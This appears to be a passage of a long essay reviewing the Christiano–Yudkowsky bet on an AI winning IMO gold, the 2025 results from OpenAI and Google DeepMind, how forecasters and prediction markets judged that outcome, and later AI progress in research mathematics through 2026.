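On the day Christiano published his post, readers could already bet on the outcome at Manifold, a site where people trade mostly in play money. The market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, was to resolve "yes" if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded, so traders had to guess what the two would accept. In January 2025, some traders argued that a new model could win by solving the 2024 problems, provided it had never seen them. Christiano answered that he would now judge only by the 2025 contest.

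He later posted full criteria, which *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* (2025) reported in early June, more than a month before the contest. They loosened the 2019 rules substantially by letting the AI write its proofs either in a formal language or in prose that met the standards for contestants. The AI could draft many proofs but had to choose one per problem itself. The ban on partial credit and the limit of four and a half hours a day did not change.

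Christiano expected companies to report running times vaguely, so he wrote a rule for that case. If a company gave a running time only for the problems its system had solved, he would assume that the system had divided its time equally among the problems it had not yet solved. For example, if a system solved one problem almost instantly, solved another in three hours and failed on the third, he would split the four and a half hours allowed equally between the last two. Each would get two and a quarter hours, so the three-hour solution would not count.

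By 15 July 2025, the software and computers had to exist, and someone had to have chosen the system for the attempt. A company could not run a hundred systems and report whichever won gold. Christiano would give the company the benefit of the doubt if the attempt came within a week of the contest and nothing suggested later adjustments. He would also accept the company's own marking if it looked defensible.

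Christiano admitted that "by the end of 2025" and "before the 2025 IMO" were different conditions. He would have said 10% instead of 8% if a company could attempt the 2025 paper until December. He thought it obvious that neither of them had meant to let an AI attempt any past olympiad at any time. This was less obvious than he thought, because Yudkowsky's 2021 comment had proposed past problems as a test, as long as the AI had not trained on them. If the summer's results had fallen short and a model had solved old papers in the autumn, the two might have disputed the outcome of the bet.

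The results of July 2025 made that unnecessary:

| Christiano's criterion | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs, or prose to contestants' standards | Prose, in a clipped and odd style | Prose that the markers found clear |
| One final proof per problem | Yes | Yes |
| Enough complete solutions for gold | Five, exactly enough | Five, exactly enough |
| 4.5 hours for each day's problems | Yes, by its own account | Yes, by its own account |
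| System fixed before the contest | No sign of later changes | No sign of later changes |
| Defensible marking | Three former medallists | The olympiad's coordinators |

OpenAI's case was weaker than Google DeepMind's. In its announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025), OpenAI apologised for the model's "distinct style", and some readers found the proofs almost impossible to follow. A strict judge might have questioned whether a contestant could submit such a script. Google DeepMind's result did not have this problem, and the bet needed only one success. Nobody outside the companies could verify when they had finalised their systems, but both announced their results within the week that Christiano had allowed.

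### The market and the settlement

Opinion on Manifold moved a long way over the last year of the bet. DeepMind's silver in July 2024 pushed the price up sharply, to 69%. It was still near 70% that autumn, after OpenAI had shown that a general model could do well in mathematics by thinking for longer. In January 2025, after OpenAI announced o3, the price reached 85%, which one trader called "a pretty crazy vibeshift" compared with the year before.

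The price then fell from 82% in the spring to 45% on 12 July, three days before the contest, and to around 40% by the eve of OpenAI's announcement. Part of the reason may be that the price depended on more than mathematical ability. Traders on Manifold had listed other ways for the market to resolve "no": the problems might be a poor fit for the AI, the time limit might be too tight, or DeepMind might decide that an attempt was not worthwhile. As the contest approached and no company announced an entry, the last possibility looked more likely.

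OpenAI's announcement on 19 July sent the price to 93%. One commenter under Christiano's original post thought the result did not yet meet the bet's standards but was close to a win for Yudkowsky. According to a later comment there, the market had resolved "yes", "with Paul confirming". This is a second-hand report of Christiano's concession, but it fits the market's rule that one of the two men had to acknowledge the success. That spring, Yudkowsky had written on Manifold that he expected the two of them to work out how the debate had been settled "from our own viewpoints", and hoped they would write it up.

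Manifold had also run a second version of the market, in which traders could win cash prizes. It closed that version because the resolution criteria were not precise enough for a "sweepstakes" market. It resolved the market "N/A" on 9 December 2024, seven months before the contest, so that resolution does not indicate who won the bet.

Yudkowsky's complaint about the open-source rule turned out to be justified. Neither winning model was public, so if he and Christiano had kept the Grand Challenge's rules as written, Christiano would have won.

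Christiano was also right about the hardest problem. In 2025 this was problem 6, in combinatorics, and neither company's model solved it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), thought the outcome was not entirely clear-cut because much of Christiano's doubt had been about that problem. But Yudkowsky had never given a probability for it, so their forecasts on it can't be compared.

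### The gold Christiano had expected

When Christiano set out his criteria in 2025, he also described how he had thought he might lose. His main worry had been a theorem prover like gpt-f, an earlier OpenAI program that used a language model to suggest steps in formal proofs. Such a program would solve the geometry, the easier problems 1 and 4, and familiar types of algebra or number theory problems, but not hard combinatorics. It would still win in a year when four solutions were enough. He thought these abilities would suffice in 10% to 20% of years.

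DeepMind's silver in 2024 came very close to this, with four problems solved, none of them in combinatorics. The score was one point short of gold, but even with that point the systems would have been too slow to settle the bet.

The systems that won gold a year later were general language models writing prose, and they needed five solutions. The exam was still favorable to them, but in a different way. Over 15% of the students solved problem 3, a larger share than in any of the previous ten years. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any AI had solved. Christiano had imagined an easy year as one in which a machine could skip two problems and still win gold. In 2025 it could skip only one, but the other five were within reach.

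## How other forecasts fared and what the gold medals were taken to show

Christiano and Yudkowsky both thought an AI gold medal by 2025 unlikely, and forecasters with excellent records thought it even less likely. Other questions about the same medal were still open, or trading at "no", after AI systems had reached the score, because they had conditions about open-source code or who had to confirm the result. People also disagreed about what the medals implied for research mathematics, and the events of 2026 settled much of that disagreement.

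### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Eighty were superforecasters, people with a proven record on short-range questions, and 89 were experts. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy, but four months of discussion hardly changed either group's views, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025).

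Participants also forecast when an AI would win gold at the IMO. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave the 2025 result a 2.3% probability and domain experts gave it 8.6%. The institute counted the gold-level scores of July 2025 as a success, and its summary does not mention Lean or open-source code. If it had applied the Grand Challenge's written rules, no AI would have won by 2025, and the superforecasters would have been slightly more accurate than the domain experts.

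Because an AI did win gold, the experts' forecast of 8.6% scored log₂(8.6 / 2.3) ≈ 1.9 bits more than the superforecasters' 2.3%. The superforecasters would have led by only about 0.1 bits if no AI had won. The experts' figure is close to Christiano's 8%. Yudkowsky's 16% beats the superforecasters' figure by 2.8 bits, although the superforecasters could revise their forecasts until October 2022, eight months after Christiano published the terms of the bet.

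Both groups also underestimated AI on three benchmarks: MATH (contest problems with short answers), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---:|---:|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
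| IMO gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Adding up the four rows gives about six bits of evidence in the experts' favor, which would multiply their weight by more than 60. That is far too much, because the four outcomes are not independent. Anyone who expected language models to improve slowly would have missed all four.

The tournament's wider results are also a reason for caution. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, and the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across those 38. The experts did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters on both AI and hydrogen, but were more accurate only on AI.

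The institute also found no correlation between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk. The experts were more worried about AI in the long run, but their better forecast of the IMO is little reason to trust their views on long-run risk.

Superforecasters had underestimated AI before. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment in which the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. Experts and superforecasters both predicted scores that were too low on the MATH benchmark. By the second year, the machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress.

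Working in the field did not guarantee a good forecast. Alexander Wei, who announced OpenAI's gold, had predicted in 2021 that AI would score 30% on MATH by July 2025. Wei estimates in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* that a top human needs about one minute for a MATH problem and about 100 minutes for an IMO problem.

### Questions that the winners could not settle

The forecasting site Metaculus had separate questions for different versions of the achievement. In July 2025, just before the gold medals, its forecasters expected a publicly available language model to win gold around 10 January 2026 and an open-source AI to do so around 21 June 2026. On the Metaculus question *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023), they gave a 17% chance that someone would win the AIMO Prize's main award in 2025.

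OpenAI and Google DeepMind won gold with private models, which did not count for the open-source question. The estimate in Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) moved later, to 15 August 2026, and by September 2025 it was 28 August 2026. A likely reason is that the 2025 contest had passed without an open-source winner and the next one was a year away. The open system MAGENTA reached a gold score within weeks of that date, but the 2026 contest was already over, so it is debatable whether the result should count.

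A prediction market with about $1 million in trades was to resolve "yes" if any AI won a gold medal by the end of 2025, according to its rules as reproduced by Struct. But the rules named the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize as the sources that would decide this. The Grand Challenge had no active committee to declare a winner, and the AIMO Prize was only for open models. The last recorded trades priced "no" at 99.9 cents on the dollar, so traders regarded the outcome as settled. People who had bought "yes" stood to lose their money even if they had correctly predicted that an AI would reach gold.

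Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* had nearly the same defect. It relied on the same inactive committee and on XTX Markets, the AIMO Prize's funder, to verify the result. Mantic's play-money market, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)*, avoided the problem. It linked to the Grand Challenge but had different rules, which allowed proofs in either prose or a formal language, kept the students' time limits and used reliable publications to determine the result. The July gold medals met those rules.

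### Whether the 2025 problems could show anything new

Before the contest, the research organisation Epoch AI (2025) set out which results would be informative. It began with AlphaProof's solution to problem 6 of 2024, which asked for a proof that any function with one given property also has another. People solve the problem by proving general facts about the function, such as that it never takes the same value twice. AlphaProof instead applied the given property repeatedly to build a long case-by-case proof. None of the seven solutions in the official marking guide resembled AlphaProof's.

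Epoch AI therefore thought that even a gold medal would reveal little if AlphaProof won it by grinding in this way. It was looking for a creative solution, which would suggest that AI can go beyond its training data. A medal cannot show this, because the medal cutoff depends only on how hard the students found the problems.

It gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold, assuming that Google released a result, and predicted that almost any such gold would come from grinding. It gave a 60% chance that at least one language model would solve three problems, for a bronze or silver, and a 5% chance that a language model would either find a creative solution or solve problem 3 or 6.

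Two language models then solved five problems, including problem 3, so the event given a 5% chance happened. Epoch AI argued that this meant little because problem 3 was unusually easy that year. Evan Chen, a US team coach who rates the difficulty of olympiad problems, rated the five solved problems 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25. Gemini Deep Think had already solved a US olympiad problem rated 30. The unsolved problem 6 was rated 50.

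The mathematics supports this view of problem 3. The problem concerns functions f such that f(a) divides bᵃ − f(b)^f(a) for all positive whole numbers a and b. Setting both equal to n shows that f(n) divides nⁿ. The obvious next step is to try prime numbers, which leads to the rest of the solution.

Problem 1 counts against Epoch AI's argument, though. It involves covering a triangular array of points with lines, and Chen gave it the lowest difficulty rating. A person can see that in a large enough triangle one line must run along a side, so removing that line leaves the same problem on a smaller triangle. The two winning models needed paragraphs of algebra for this step, and none of the public models that MathArena tested could solve the problem. Chen's ratings measure difficulty for people, and a problem that is easy for people can still be new to AI.

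Epoch AI did concede that the models had become more reliable, since they had one submission per problem and wrote five proofs without a gap. This is a substantial concession, because a model that solves each of five problems 60% of the time will solve all five in only 8% of attempts, compared with 77% for a model that solves each problem 95% of the time.

### The argument from method

Other people cared more about how the models had solved the problems than about which ones they had solved. Wei said in the announcement that OpenAI had achieved the result "not via narrow, task-specific methodology" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). Mowshowitz, in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, thought this claim was the most impressive thing about the result. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level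 Math* describes a two-month effort by three people, who used general-purpose reinforcement learning and no formal tools.

AlphaProof learned from a reward that Lean supplied, so its method works only where a computer can check the answer. Lean can't check proofs written in prose, but if OpenAI could train a model to write reliable ones, similar training might work in other subjects where experts can recognise a good answer but no program can verify it.

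In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* (2025), Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that neither company had explained why its system was so much better than earlier ones, so there was little reason to believe that the unknown techniques would work elsewhere. They also thought the odd style of OpenAI's proofs suggested that its system was not a standard language model. Google DeepMind had given Gemini a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, which makes its gold weaker evidence for a general method.

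This was a fair objection in July 2025. Huang and Yang's success with the public Gemini 2.5 Pro only partly answered it, because they included problem-specific hints in two of their five cases. A year later Claude Opus 5, a general model working without tools, solved all six problems on a new exam paper. This shows that a general language model can solve a full paper without a formal prover, though it does not show what OpenAI did in 2025.

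### Predictions about research mathematics

Many mathematicians warned against inferring too much from a school contest. Marcus and Davis cited Kevin Buzzard's view that success on olympiad problems would not necessarily lead to progress in research. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* noted that a research problem can take nine years rather than nine hours. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, asked whether an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis was now clearly on the horizon, and answered "Obviously not." He listed obstacles such as long-term planning, unclear rewards and lack of training data, but said some or all of them might be solved soon.

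Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted just before the contest that there would be AI "world-class mathematicians" within a year. Marcus and Davis called this "pure fantasy". By their count, AI had proved only one theorem of even middling importance on its own, in 1996.

The first results of 2026 were modest. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that in January GPT-5.2 Pro proved several of the many conjectures Paul Erdős left, mostly easy ones that few people had worked on. One turned out to be a problem from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test. In February, eleven mathematicians released ten lemmas from their current research, and an OpenAI model proved about five of them.

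In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs of n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős had conjectured that the maximum grows barely faster than n. The model found a counterexample using algebraic number theory, and nine mathematicians checked and explained the argument. Many thought the argument novel enough for a top journal. Epoch AI had hoped to see this kind of creativity at the olympiad, and it came ten months after the gold medals. In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, another famous problem.

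Marcus and Davis were wrong to call Schmidt's forecast fantasy. Whether it fully came true depends on what counts as a world-class mathematician. If the term includes choosing good questions and developing theories, a list of solved problems is not enough evidence to decide.

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof, found by working with Claude, is 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. The communities confirmed that it proves mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted, and ran it through several independent proof checkers. Their four criteria came from questions Buzzard had posted eight days earlier.

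Litt's example had come true, or nearly so, within sixteen months. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a description of months of repeated work with Claude under expert guidance. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Litt was writing about autonomous research, whereas here a person did some of the long-term planning. Five olympiad solutions were still poor evidence that such a proof was coming, but anyone who took Litt's caution as a forecast of slow progress was badly misled.

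### The wider record of AI forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Advances they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months.

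Some of the largest forecasting errors were about mathematics. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054. Liu notes that OpenAI's September 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which Todd thought met this standard, concerned a version with an added force and not the prize problem. The Riemann hypothesis is also one of the seven, so if its solution counts as AI's despite Alpöge's help, the median was off by about 28 years.

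Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Like Buzzard and Litt, he had expected a wide gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new insight. He also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but AI reached 94% by September.

He gives two reasons for guessing low. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. When progress is steady, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it more like a rise from 10% to 12%.

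Forecasters did better on the economy. Most, including Todd, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026, and there were none.
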